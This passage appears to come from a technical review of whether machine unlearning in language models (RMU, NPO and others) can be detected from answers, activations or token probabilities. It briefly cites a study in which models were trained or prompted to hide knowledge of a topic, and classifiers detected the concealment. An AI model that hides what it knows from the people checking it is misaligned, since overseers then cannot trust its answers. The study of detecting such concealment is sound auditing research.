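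| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 1,300 | 5–7 | 63.36% → 59.64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 460 | 350 | 8–10 | 77.56% → 76.16% |
| Yi-34B | 300 | 350 | 13–15 | 72.35% → 70.63% |

The choice of layers is probably the least serious difference. These models have 32, 32, 48 and 60 layers, so RMU acts between a fifth and a quarter of the way up each one. The other two settings differ much more. The two larger models have a far larger c, which makes the target more distant, and less than a third of the γ, which puts less weight on keeping the processing of harmless text unchanged.

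A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose RMU could not distinguish harmless text from forget-set text at all, so that the forget loss and the retain loss pulled on the same hidden state. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the original hidden state and $\mathbf{h}$ the new one, the combined loss is smallest at

$$\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_0 = \frac{c\,\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{h}_0}{1+\gamma}$$

If the random vector **v** has length 1 and we leave out $\mathbf{h}_0$ on the right-hand side, the hidden state moves by about c/(1+γ), which is 0.005 for Zephyr-7B, 0.03 for Llama, 1.3 for Qwen and 0.9 for Yi-34B. In practice RMU largely distinguishes the two kinds of text, so the real shifts on harmless text should be much smaller. More importantly, the figures mean little without the usual length of each model's hidden states, because a shift of 1.3 might be large for one model and negligible for another.

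*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) likewise suggests that RMU works when c is larger than the typical length of the hidden states for forget-set text. Chen and colleagues list c but not those lengths, so we can't tell from their settings whether RMU pushed Yi-34B harder than Zephyr-7B. Differences in settings wouldn't fully explain how detectability varies anyway, because Qwen has the largest c of the four models and is no easier to detect than Llama.

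The damage unlearning does to a model's general ability fits the results about as well as size does. RMU lowered MMLU scores by 1.0 point for Zephyr-7B, 1.4 for Qwen, 1.7 for Yi-34B and 3.7 for Llama. This order, like the order by size, matches the order of detectability on unrelated prompts except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Models whose general behaviour changed more may therefore be easier to detect regardless of size, but four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

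A larger model could make unlearning either harder or easier to detect from unrelated answers. It might have enough capacity to keep forget-set text well separated from everything else, so that unlearning would affect its other answers less. But it might also write more consistently, which would make a small change in its habits easier to notice. Chen and colleagues don't test either idea, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to models larger than the ones they studied.

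### What a fair test of size would need

A fair test of size would compare several models from one family, such as Qwen3, whose models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and have much more in common than Zephyr and Yi do. It would have to use the same questions, sampling settings and encoder for every size.

The harder part is to apply RMU equally strongly to each model. Using the same c for all of them wouldn't work, because their hidden states differ in length. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* proposes a variant called Adaptive RMU, which could help. It replaces c with a multiple of the original hidden state's length, so the forget loss becomes

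$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\,\big\lVert M_\theta(x) - \kappa\,\lVert M_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2\,\mathbf{u} \big\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's weights, **u** is a random vector of length 1, and κ (β in the paper) is a number the developer chooses. With κ = 5, every target is five times as long as the hidden state it replaces, whatever the model's size.

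The layers would also have to be at the same relative depth. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) applied RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33 of one model and found that unlearning became markedly unstable at layer 33. The effect also varied with c, especially at the shallow and deep layers, and the paper recommends using the middle layers. If a size comparison used layer 7 in every model, unlearning would act on a different stage of processing in each.

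Equal settings still might not produce equal unlearning, because larger models usually know more to begin with. Qwen2.5-14B answered 80.54% of the biosecurity questions correctly before RMU and Zephyr-7B 64.65%, but both fell to about 30%, so Qwen lost more. The researchers could instead adjust the settings until every model has forgotten the same amount and lost the same amount on MMLU. Ideally they would compare the models both ways, since a size effect that appeared only with equal settings might be caused by differences in how much the unlearning damaged each model. They would also need several unlearned copies of every size, and several classifiers for each copy, to separate the effect of size from chance.

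*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports finding no earlier systematic study of how model size affects the success of unlearning, and runs one on the Qwen2.5 family. It uses TOFU's fictitious authors, whom every model has to learn about from scratch. Larger models may still learn this material more thoroughly, because earlier work suggests that they memorise more of their training data. The study measures how well each model forgets and what else it loses, but not whether the unlearning can be detected.

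The closest existing test of size and detection is by Ashok and colleagues, who compared six sizes of Qwen3. As before, their models hid knowledge of a topic and wrote stories about other things. This time they trained the classifier on the same model it judged, as Chen and colleagues did. For models trained to hide their knowledge with direct preference optimization, the classifier detected the hiding reliably at every size, including 0.6 billion parameters, so a strong trace does not require a large model. But if accuracy is already close to 100% for the smallest model, it can't rise much with size, so the experiment can't show whether a subtler method such as RMU would leave a clearer trace in larger models.

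The trend was reversed for models that hid a topic because of an instruction in the prompt, with larger models being harder to detect. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier gave every story the same label. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter classifier with one of 8 or 70 billion made no difference. This isn't unlearning, because an instruction doesn't change the weights, but it shows that a subtle change in behaviour can become harder to detect as models grow.

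## Why are some unlearning methods easier to detect than others?

NPO is much easier to detect than RMU. A classifier that sees only the text recognises almost every answer from an NPO-unlearned model, whatever the question is about. Chen and colleagues report these accuracies for NPO, again with classifiers trained on equal numbers of WMDP and MMLU answers:

| Test prompts | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yi-34B |
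|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 99.72% | 100% | 99.72% | 99.86% |
| MMLU | 99.86% | 99.72% | 99.72% | 98.87% |
| UltraChat | 99.16% | 99.72% | 99.44% | 99.15% |

The classifier's lowest accuracy after NPO was 98.87%, or eight mistakes in 710 answers. The difference from RMU is clearest for Zephyr-7B. The classifier was close to guessing on that model's MMLU answers after RMU, but it classified all but one correctly after NPO.

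The classifier also generalizes better to datasets it wasn't trained on. When trained only on WMDP answers, it scores at least 97.46% on MMLU and UltraChat for every model, whereas most of the RMU classifiers trained the same way score near chance. Classifiers trained only on MMLU answers score above 99% on WMDP and UltraChat.

Unexpectedly, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B that was trained only on MMLU answers is less accurate on MMLU (85.93%) than on WMDP (100%) or UltraChat (99.72%). Chen and colleagues write that accuracy stays above 97% whatever the training data, so the 85.93% figure may be a misprint.

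So the same features reveal NPO in answers about viruses and in answers about economics. Answers from the RMU model on the two topics shared few features that a classifier could use.

### What the NPO models write

Sample answers suggest that some unlearning methods are easier to detect because they change the model's output more. One MMLU question gives a country's real GDP per head in 1990 and 2000 and asks how much the economy grew. The original Zephyr-7B states the formula for percentage change, puts in the numbers and gets 50%. The RMU-unlearned copy does the same calculation in nearly the same words, except that it writes "starting value" where the original writes "old value", so a classifier struggles to tell the two apart. The NPO-unlearned copy writes "Solution:" followed by a few stray words and commas.

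NPO unlearning also disrupts Yi-34B's output. When asked an MMLU question about public health, the unlearned model produces a string of placeholder tokens, which are vocabulary entries a model should never write in normal use. It does the same when asked about viruses.

Chen and colleagues write that NPO occasionally causes "minor formatting artifacts" on general questions, but that the models still choose the correct options. Neither sample contains a choice. A model whose writing has badly deteriorated can still do fairly well on multiple-choice exams, because these are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, without asking the model to write anything.

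For Yi-34B, Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the unlearned models' answers match the original's, over 3,000 prompts from each benchmark. One measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words:

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of words in the unlearned model's answer that also appear in the original model's answer, and R is the share of words in the original model's answer that also appear in the unlearned model's. ROUGE-L is similar but counts only words that occur in the same order. BERTScore compares the words' vectors in the BERT encoder, so synonyms also raise the score.

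| Prompts | Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | RMU | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.785 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.698 |
| MMLU | RMU | 0.249 | 0.151 | 0.770 |
| MMLU | NPO | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.684 |

For two 100-word answers, a ROUGE-1 of 0.249 means about 25 shared words, and 0.016 means one or two. The model unlearned with NPO gives answers to general questions that differ as much from the original model's as its answers about the forgotten topics do.

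The RMU figures are harder to interpret because two answers sampled from the same untouched model would also differ in wording, and we don't know by how much. We therefore can't say how much of the gap between 0.249 and 1 is due to unlearning. BERTScore also seems to be a poor guide to damage, since RMU's garbled WMDP answers score as slightly closer to the original than its fluent MMLU answers do.

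NPO damages different models in different ways. On MMLU prompts, the average entropy of Zephyr-7B's next-token probabilities fell from 3.37 to 0.46, so the model became far more certain of its next token. Yi-34B's rose from 1.89 to 5.97, so its probability spread over many more tokens. A classifier trained on one of these models might therefore do badly on the other, even though each is easy to recognise after training on examples from it.

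### A method that pushes harder, or a broken model?

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how NPO and RMU are designed. NPO explicitly trains the model to move away from its earlier behaviour, which they say often causes "aggressive forgetting" and changes the model as a whole. RMU changes the internal representations of forget-set text in a few layers, which leaves a subtler trace in other answers.

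Their own scores show that the NPO runs were aggressive, but not that they forgot more. The table gives the percentage points each model lost:

| Model | MMLU, RMU | MMLU, NPO | Biosecurity, RMU | Biosecurity, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 8.8 | 31.1 | 43.0 | 18.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 | 5.5 | 50.9 | 41.1 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
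| Yi-34B | 1.7 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 20.7 | 18.9 |

NPO reduced every model's general ability more than RMU did, and removed less cybersecurity knowledge from every model. Each method removed more biosecurity knowledge than the other from two models. The difference in general ability was largest for Yi-34B, whose MMLU score fell from 72.35% to 41.54% after NPO but only to 70.63% after RMU. NPO also removed slightly less of Yi-34B's knowledge on both topics.

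Alternatively, these particular NPO runs may have damaged the models, and the classifier may be detecting the damage. NPO's forget loss applies only to forget-set text, so its effect on an answer about economics depends on how strongly the retain loss protects that answer and how hard the developer trains. Chen and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 2 for Llama and 1 for the other three models. They list the learning rates but not NPO's constant β. A very small β would have made these runs behave like gradient ascent, which is prone to collapse.

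If damage is the explanation, a trained classifier may be unnecessary, because a rule that flags any answer with placeholder tokens or fewer than ten words might do nearly as well. Chen and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so we don't know how much of the 99% requires LLM2Vec.

Qwen2.5-14B is the best evidence against the damage explanation. It lost only 5.5 points on MMLU after NPO, yet the classifier identified 99.4% to 99.7% of its answers. Llama lost 3.7 points after RMU, and the classifier reached only 78.87% on its MMLU answers and 67.60% on its chat answers. A 1.8-point difference in MMLU losses can hardly account for gaps of 21 and 32 points in detection.

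Contrary to what this argument assumes, exam scores don't reflect the quality of the writing. After NPO, Zephyr-7B still scored 48.01% on MMLU, well above the 25% expected from guessing, while writing almost nothing. Chen and colleagues print sample answers from Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B but not from Qwen, so Qwen could be writing placeholder tokens as well.

The paper's entropy table could have helped settle this, but its values for the NPO-unlearned Qwen appear to be a copying error. They are identical to the original model's on all four measures, for both MMLU and WMDP prompts, which can't be right for a model whose biosecurity score fell from 80.54% to 39.43%.

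Damage to the models probably explains most of the near-perfect detection accuracy for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, but it is unclear whether it does for Qwen. A milder version of NPO might still be easy to detect. Ashok and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimization, the method NPO is based on, and a classifier recognised them reliably even though they still wrote readable stories.

### What milder NPO settings would show

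The two explanations predict different results for an NPO-unlearned model that still writes well. If NPO's objective leaves its own trace, the classifier should remain accurate on that model's general answers. If the classifier is detecting damage, its accuracy should fall, perhaps to the level seen with RMU.

To test this, the researchers could save the model every 20 steps of the 140-step run, which would give seven copies ranging from barely changed to fully unlearned. They could then train a classifier for each copy and compare the classifier's accuracy with how much the copy has forgotten and how well it writes. An easier test would use the existing models. The researchers could use a simple rule to discard broken answers, then see how well the classifier does on the rest, though few answers may remain for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

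It is certainly possible to run NPO with less damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with a retain weight of 50 and β = 0.1. The model's MMLU score fell from 66.3% to 63.1%, a loss of 3.2 points instead of the 8.8 in the main study. Its perplexity on general Wikipedia text rose by only about 10%. (This is the model's own perplexity on existing text, so it measures how well the model can still predict ordinary writing.)

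The milder run removed less biosecurity knowledge than the main study (a score of 52.9% against 26.86%) but more cybersecurity knowledge (27.6% against 37.24%). Ataee and Triantafillou also trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, for 500 steps and chose their own retain loss, so the two runs differ in several ways. They did not train a classifier to recognise the result. Still, their run shows that NPO's objective doesn't inevitably cause the severe general damage seen in the main study.

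### Does the change stay near the forgotten topic?

RMU and NPO are only two of many unlearning methods. Ataee and Triantafillou compare twelve on four models, which gives some idea of how detectable the others might be. Their framework, TRIAGE, examines the model's weights to estimate how far the effects of unlearning spread.

It uses three collections of text. The forget text covers the knowledge to be removed. The adjacent text comes from the same field but should be unaffected, such as general biology or ordinary programming material. The general text is from Wikipedia. For each collection C and each weight θᵢ, TRIAGE measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight:

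$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The prediction loss on a text x is $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$. If a small change to a weight would greatly alter this loss, the weight has a high sensitivity. TRIAGE gathers the sensitivities into one long vector for the original model and another for the unlearned model θ′, then computes the relative change:

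$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta) - \hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

The main ratio compares the change on general text with the larger of the two changes near the forgotten topic:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta(\text{general})}{\max\left(\Delta(\text{forget}),\,\Delta(\text{adjacent})\right)}$$

A small ρ means the effect is mostly confined to the field of the forgotten topic, while a ρ near or above 1 means it reaches general text about as strongly.

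TRIAGE first labels a model a "no-op" if all three changes are below 1.5%, because the unlearning barely did anything. If ρ is at least 0.75 and general text has changed by more than 1%, it calls the unlearning "globally destructive". Otherwise, it calls the unlearning "partially localized" if forget text changed more than adjacent text, and "collateral dominant" if not. The threshold of 0.75 comes from the data. Across 65 combinations of method and model, no value of ρ fell between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that gap gives the same labels.

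These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning WMDP topics. The values of ρ follow from the reported changes, and the original model scored 66.3% on MMLU.

| Method | Forget text | Adjacent text | General text | ρ | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 0.03 | 64.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 0.08 | 60.4% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 0.15 | 63.1% |
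| Direct preference optimization | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 0.01 | 64.5% |
| LoKU with FILA | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 0.85 | 25.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 2.22 | 26.9% |
| SPUL | 5.24% | 5.54% | 21.87% | 3.95 | 24.1% |

LoKU trains adapters that start from weights important to the forget set. SPUL learns a sequence of artificial tokens and puts it in front of every prompt.

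Gradient ascent, LoKU and SPUL each damage Llama's general abilities, leaving its MMLU score no better than guessing and raising its perplexity on general text at least a thousandfold. A text-based classifier would almost certainly recognise these models from any answer, as it did the NPO models in the main study.

The milder NPO run belongs to a different group, collateral dominant, and changed adjacent text about twice as much as forget text. Its effect on general text is uncertain because the 95% margin of error, ±4.57 points, is larger than the change. A classifier might therefore have trouble detecting this run from ordinary chat but do well with harmless questions close to the forgotten topic. On MMLU's computer security questions, Llama answered 58 out of 100 correctly after either NPO or RMU, compared with 82 after ATU, a method that left the model almost unchanged. An outsider who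 asked about many subjects could find such a weak spot without knowing what the developer removed.

RMU is the only one of the twelve methods that qualifies as partially localized on this model. Its 0.24% change on general text is about the same as ATU's 0.21%. Chen and colleagues also describe RMU as local, but a classifier may still detect unlearning when this change is small. Their RMU-unlearned Llama was detectable from its MMLU answers well above chance. They used a larger scaling constant, and their model lost more general ability, so the two Llamas may not be equally easy to detect.

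Ataee and Triantafillou also found that changes inside a model often predict its behaviour poorly. Direct preference optimization changed the sensitivities for adjacent text by 17.82%, yet accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Across the twelve methods, they measured how selectively unlearning affected the forget text relative to adjacent text, both in the weights and in exam answers. The correlation between the two measures was −0.13, effectively zero. Internal changes match behaviour better on general text, where large changes do accompany a collapse in accuracy. TRIAGE is therefore much more useful for predicting that a method will be easy to detect than for predicting that it will be hard. It doesn't include a trace classifier, so even the easy cases are predictions.

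### The same method can leave different traces

These labels apply to particular runs, and most methods get different labels on different models. On WMDP, for example, RMU is partially localized in both Llama models, collateral dominant in Zephyr-7B, and a no-op in Qwen3-32B.

A detection score means little on its own, as the Qwen3-32B result shows. After RMU, the model answered 83.0% of the biosecurity questions correctly, up slightly from 81.5%. A classifier would presumably struggle to recognise this model as unlearned, but only because the model hadn't forgotten anything. Ataee and Triantafillou list one set of RMU settings, with a scaling constant of 6.5, which suits Zephyr-7B. The main study used far larger values for its two biggest models, so 6.5 was probably much too weak for Qwen3-32B.

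How easy unlearning is to detect also depends on the material removed. The main study removed only WMDP topics, which the models had learned during their original training along with much related knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou also tested models on material learned through recent fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B unlearned a set of books it had learned this way, NPO changed the forget text by 13.29% but changed adjacent text from the same fictional world by just 0.03%. With news articles, both NPO and RMU were no-ops.

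NPO might therefore be much harder to detect after removing a book than after removing biosecurity knowledge. But a near-zero result, as with the news articles, could mean either that removing a small amount of recently learned material requires very little change or that the unlearning failed. Researchers would have to check how much the model forgot before concluding that a method is hard to detect.

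### Methods that aim for coherent answers

The most obvious sign of RMU is the nonsense a model writes about the forgotten topic. Some newer methods try to prevent this by replacing RMU's random target with a meaningful one. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A 2025 method by Shen and colleagues moves the hidden states of forget-set text towards those of questions about made-up entities, which a model can't answer but can respond to coherently. ReVa, from 2026, moves the hidden states towards a direction associated with refusal.

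Coherent answers would remove the easiest clue to unlearning, but they wouldn't make the unlearned model's answers match the original's. If the original explains how a virus spreads and the unlearned copy refuses, a classifier can easily learn the difference. But refusals are also common in models that have never undergone unlearning, so they would be weak evidence to an observer who has never seen the original.

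Meaningful targets may also leave new traces in answers about other things. Dang and colleagues tested this by adding a chosen concept to the hidden states of forget-set text. Their forget loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\,\big\lVert M_\theta(x) - \left(M_{\theta_0}(x) + c\,\mathbf{w}\right)\big\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $M_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's hidden state and **w** is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept. To find **w** for truthfulness, for instance, they trained a simple classifier to separate the hidden states of true and false answers, then used its weights as the vector. Unlike RMU, which has a single target point, this method moves each text in the same direction from wherever it started.

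In one experiment, researchers removed WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B using a vector that points from negative to positive sentiment. The unlearning worked, lowering the model's WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5%, but the model also mislabelled many more negative reviews as positive. It correctly labelled 43.9% of negative reviews, compared with 82.5% for the original model and 77.1% for a model unlearned with a random vector.

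A truthfulness vector had a more welcome side effect, raising Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. A random vector left it almost unchanged at 38.4%. Whether a side effect is good or bad makes little difference for detection, because a classifier could learn to recognize a consistent change in tone or truthfulness from answers unrelated to the forgotten topic.

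Dang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random targets have weaker side effects of this kind. If **u** is a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, its overlap with a given concept vector **w** is almost certainly small:

$$P\left(|\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{w}| \le \epsilon\right) \;\ge\; 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

The bound applies when ε is greater than $\sqrt{2\ln 2/(d-1)}$. Zephyr-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so there is at least a 98.8% chance that the overlap is below 0.05, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. RMU's random target is therefore unlikely to push a model strongly towards any particular concept, such as positivity. This may partly explain why RMU leaves such a faint trace in fluent answers. If a developer replaced the random vector with a meaningful one, the model could write better about the forgotten topic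 but be easier to recognise as unlearned from its answers on other topics.

That remains a prediction, because Dang and colleagues designed these experiments to measure side effects and forgetting, not detectability. Chen and colleagues tested only RMU and NPO, so their accuracies don't show how detectable the newer methods are.

They also tested only ordinary chat models. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before its final answer, so a developer would have to keep the forgotten knowledge out of the steps as well as the answer. The steps would also give a classifier much more text to examine for each question, so it might detect methods that leave no detectable trace in a short chat reply.

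## Why do internal activations reveal what the text does not?

On MMLU questions, which are unrelated to the unlearned material, a text-based classifier can barely distinguish the answers of RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B from the original's, with an accuracy of 53.68%. A classifier that uses the model's pre-logit activations instead reaches 98.59%. RMU therefore leaves a trace in Zephyr-7B, but little of it appears in the text in a form that the text-based classifier can use.

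Chen and colleagues report these accuracies for activation-based classifiers after RMU:

| Test prompts | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 99.72% | 100% | 98.59% | 100% |
| MMLU | 98.59% | 99.72% | 98.31% | 99.86% |
| UltraChat | 99.15% | 99.44% | 99.15% | 99.86% |

The lowest accuracy, 98.31%, means 12 mistakes in 710 responses. These results show no sign that smaller models are harder to detect, since accuracy is at least as high for Zephyr-7B as for Qwen2.5-14B on every kind of prompt. The large gaps between models in the text results probably reflect how much of the trace remains in each model's writing.

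After NPO, the text-based classifier is close to perfect, so activations can add little. The activation-based classifiers are 99.44% to 100% accurate, and in three of the twelve cases they misclassify one or two more responses than the text-based classifier.

### "Soft" and "hard" outputs

Chen and colleagues call the text a "hard" output and the pre-logit activations a "soft" one. They compare this to attacks on ordinary classifiers, where the attacker may receive either only the predicted label (hard) or the scores behind it (soft). The comparison slightly overstates how accessible pre-logit activations are, because ordinary text services don't return them and an observer has to run the model to record them.

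An observer who can read the suspect model's activations also has its weights. Training the classifier also requires the original model, and an observer with both sets of weights could compare them directly. After RMU, they would find that only a few layers differ. The near-perfect accuracies are therefore more useful for showing where the trace is than for detecting unlearning in practice, unless the classifier also works on models it wasn't trained on.

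The classifier's input contains one activation vector for each token the model generates. For Zephyr-7B, that is 100 tokens times 4,096 numbers per token, or 409,600 numbers. The main text describes the classifier as a two-layer network, but the appendix lists four layers, which reduce the input to 1,024 numbers, then 256, then 128, and finally one score for each label.

The first of those four layers alone has about 419 million weights, and the default training set has only 11,600 responses. A network that size could memorise its training examples, but that wouldn't help it with new questions, let alone with UltraChat, which is absent from the training data. So the signal is real, but it is unclear how simple a classifier could be and still find it.

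### What sampling discards

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write out the last steps between the activation and the text:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here **h** is the pre-logit activation, W and **b** are the final layer's parameters, and $z_i$ is the logit for token i. The temperature T controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.

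Some information is lost before the model samples a token. A change in **h** that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, and a change that W maps to nearly zero barely changes them. Sampling discards much more. Suppose the original model gives two candidate words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the unlearned model gives them 57% and 43%. Someone who sees the probabilities can tell the models apart, but someone who sees only the chosen word can identify the model with at most 51.5% accuracy. At temperature zero, both models always choose the first word, so the text doesn't show the difference at all.

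A longer answer gives the difference between the original and unlearned models more chances to show, because each token the model picks affects the ones that follow. For the same reason, two answers from the same model also diverge. The text-based classifier has to find a consistent difference amid this ordinary variation, whereas the activation-based classifier has the vectors from before the model picks each token.

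### Looking for the shift inside the model

To find where the trace comes from, Chen and colleagues asked the original and unlearned models 3,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions and had them generate 100 tokens for each answer. They collected activations from several places in the network and looked for a direction along which the two models differed. Their method follows a 2018 technique for finding poisoned training images.

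The method puts the activation vectors into the rows of a matrix, subtracts the average row, and applies singular value decomposition:

$$\tilde{A} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad s_i = \tilde{\mathbf{a}}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_1$$

The first column of V, $\mathbf{v}_1$, is the direction along which the activations vary most, and $s_i$ is the position of the i-th activation along it. Chen and colleagues call the shift a "spectral fingerprint" if the positions for the two models form separate humps on a plot.

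For NPO, the shift is clear in the final layer of all four models. For RMU, the final layer shows no apparent shift, so Chen and colleagues looked at the layers RMU had edited. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, in which a gate projection controls which internal features are active and a down-projection turns the result into the network's output. Zephyr-7B has a subtle shift in the down-projection of layer 7. Llama-3.1-8B has a clearer one in the same place, and Qwen2.5-14B has one in the gate projection of layer 10. Yi-34B has shifts in the down-projections of layers 13, 14 and 15, strongest in 13 and 14.

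The strength of these shifts roughly matches the text-based results, with Zephyr-7B weakest and Yi-34B strongest. However, Chen and colleagues judge the shifts by eye and give no measure of their size. They could also look for shifts in up to 18 plots per model (three edited layers, two kinds of projection and three leading directions), and the clearest shift isn't always in the same kind of projection. The plots show that RMU changes how the models process unrelated questions, but an observer who didn't know which layers to examine would have to search for the change.

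### How an early change reaches the last layer

RMU edits layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, but the classifier uses activations from the end of the network. The two are connected by the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its own contribution. If $\mathbf{h}_l$ is the stream after layer l and $F_l$ is what that layer adds, then

$$\mathbf{h}_l = \mathbf{h}_{l-1} + F_l(\mathbf{h}_{l-1})$$

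Suppose the edit changes the stream by Δ at layer 7. By the last layer, L, the total change is

$$\mathbf{h}'_L - \mathbf{h}_L = \Delta + \sum_{l=8}^{L}\left[F_l(\mathbf{h}'_{l-1}) - F_l(\mathbf{h}_{l-1})\right]$$

where the primes mark the edited model. The original change is still in the sum, along with all the later layers' reactions to it. Those reactions depend on the question, so the change may look different from one answer to the next. It may also be small compared with everything else the later layers have added.

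*Compared to What?* examines the effects of RMU and NPO on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which shows how probable the forgotten answer is at that depth. After RMU, a partial trace of the answer remained in the middle layers. After NPO, the answer was less probable throughout the upper half of the network than in a model that had never learned it. This is consistent with RMU being a local edit and NPO a broader one, though it concerns forgotten facts and not unrelated questions.

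### Do the UMAP plots explain the accuracy?

A classifier is almost perfect on final-layer activations, even though the spectral plots show no difference between the two models there. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the two models' activations are well separated on a "low-dimensional nonlinear manifold", roughly a curved surface, but no linear projection reveals the separation.

Chen and colleagues' evidence is a set of plots made with supervised UMAP. UMAP arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and the supervised version also uses labels to pull points with the same label together. The original and RMU-unlearned activations form separate clusters for all four models, but some separation would be likely even if the activations contained little information about unlearning. The classifier's accuracy on new questions is much stronger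 evidence, because its predictions don't use the labels of the test responses.

Shuffling the labels and checking whether the clusters still separate would make the plots more informative. So would building the map from half the questions and then placing the other half on it without their labels.

There is also a simpler explanation that needs no curved surface. If the matrix contains equal numbers of activations from the two models, the variance along any direction **v** of length 1 is

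$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{within}}(\mathbf{v}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right)^2$$

where **δ** is the difference between the models' average activations. Singular value decomposition finds the direction with the largest total, without knowing which activations came from which model. Suppose the averages differ by 2 along one direction, where the variance within each model is only 0.1. The total there is 1.1. If the subject of the question produces a variance of 9 along another direction, the leading direction will reflect the subject and miss the unlearning. Yet a simple threshold along the first direction would separate the models with over 99.9% accuracy, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

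So a shift that is invisible in the spectral plot could still be linear. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues write that the results show unlearning traces to be "more linearly separable" in activation space, which is in tension with the nonlinear account in the main text. They don't report a linear classifier trained on the same activations, which would help resolve this.

### What token probabilities could add

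Token probabilities are intermediate between text and activations, and some services return them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and received them from 164 (23%). These endpoints returned log probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

A complete list of next-token probabilities would reveal almost as much as the activation **h** itself. RMU leaves the final matrix W unchanged, so an observer with a public copy of the original model would know W and could solve for **h**, with tens of thousands of equations for about 4,096 unknowns. Twenty values per token are far too few for this. Over a 100-token answer, they total 2,000 numbers, compared with 409,600 in Zephyr-7B's activations.

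Even a few values can reveal very small changes to a model, though. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to a model ten times before and after a change, requested one token of output each time, and averaged the log-probability of each candidate token. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

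The test had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. A method that compared 50-token responses to 25 prompts had an AUC of 0.670. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. The NPO runs in the main study had 140 steps of four examples each, at higher learning rates, so the test would very probably detect them. But none of the 290 versions had undergone unlearning, and the test can't identify the kind of change. It also requires the original model's probabilities for comparison.

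Text can sometimes do nearly as well if the observer chooses the prompts carefully. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where the two likeliest next tokens are almost tied. If g is the gap between their logits, and other tokens are negligible, the first has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, a change in the gap from 0 to 0.05 raises this probability from 50% to 99.3%, which a few repeated queries would reveal. If the gap starts at 1, the same change has no visible effect. This method detected small changes to models about as well as tests that use log-probabilities. Those models weren't unlearned, but the result suggests that Zephyr-7B's text might reveal more on specially chosen prompts than on ordinary exam questions.

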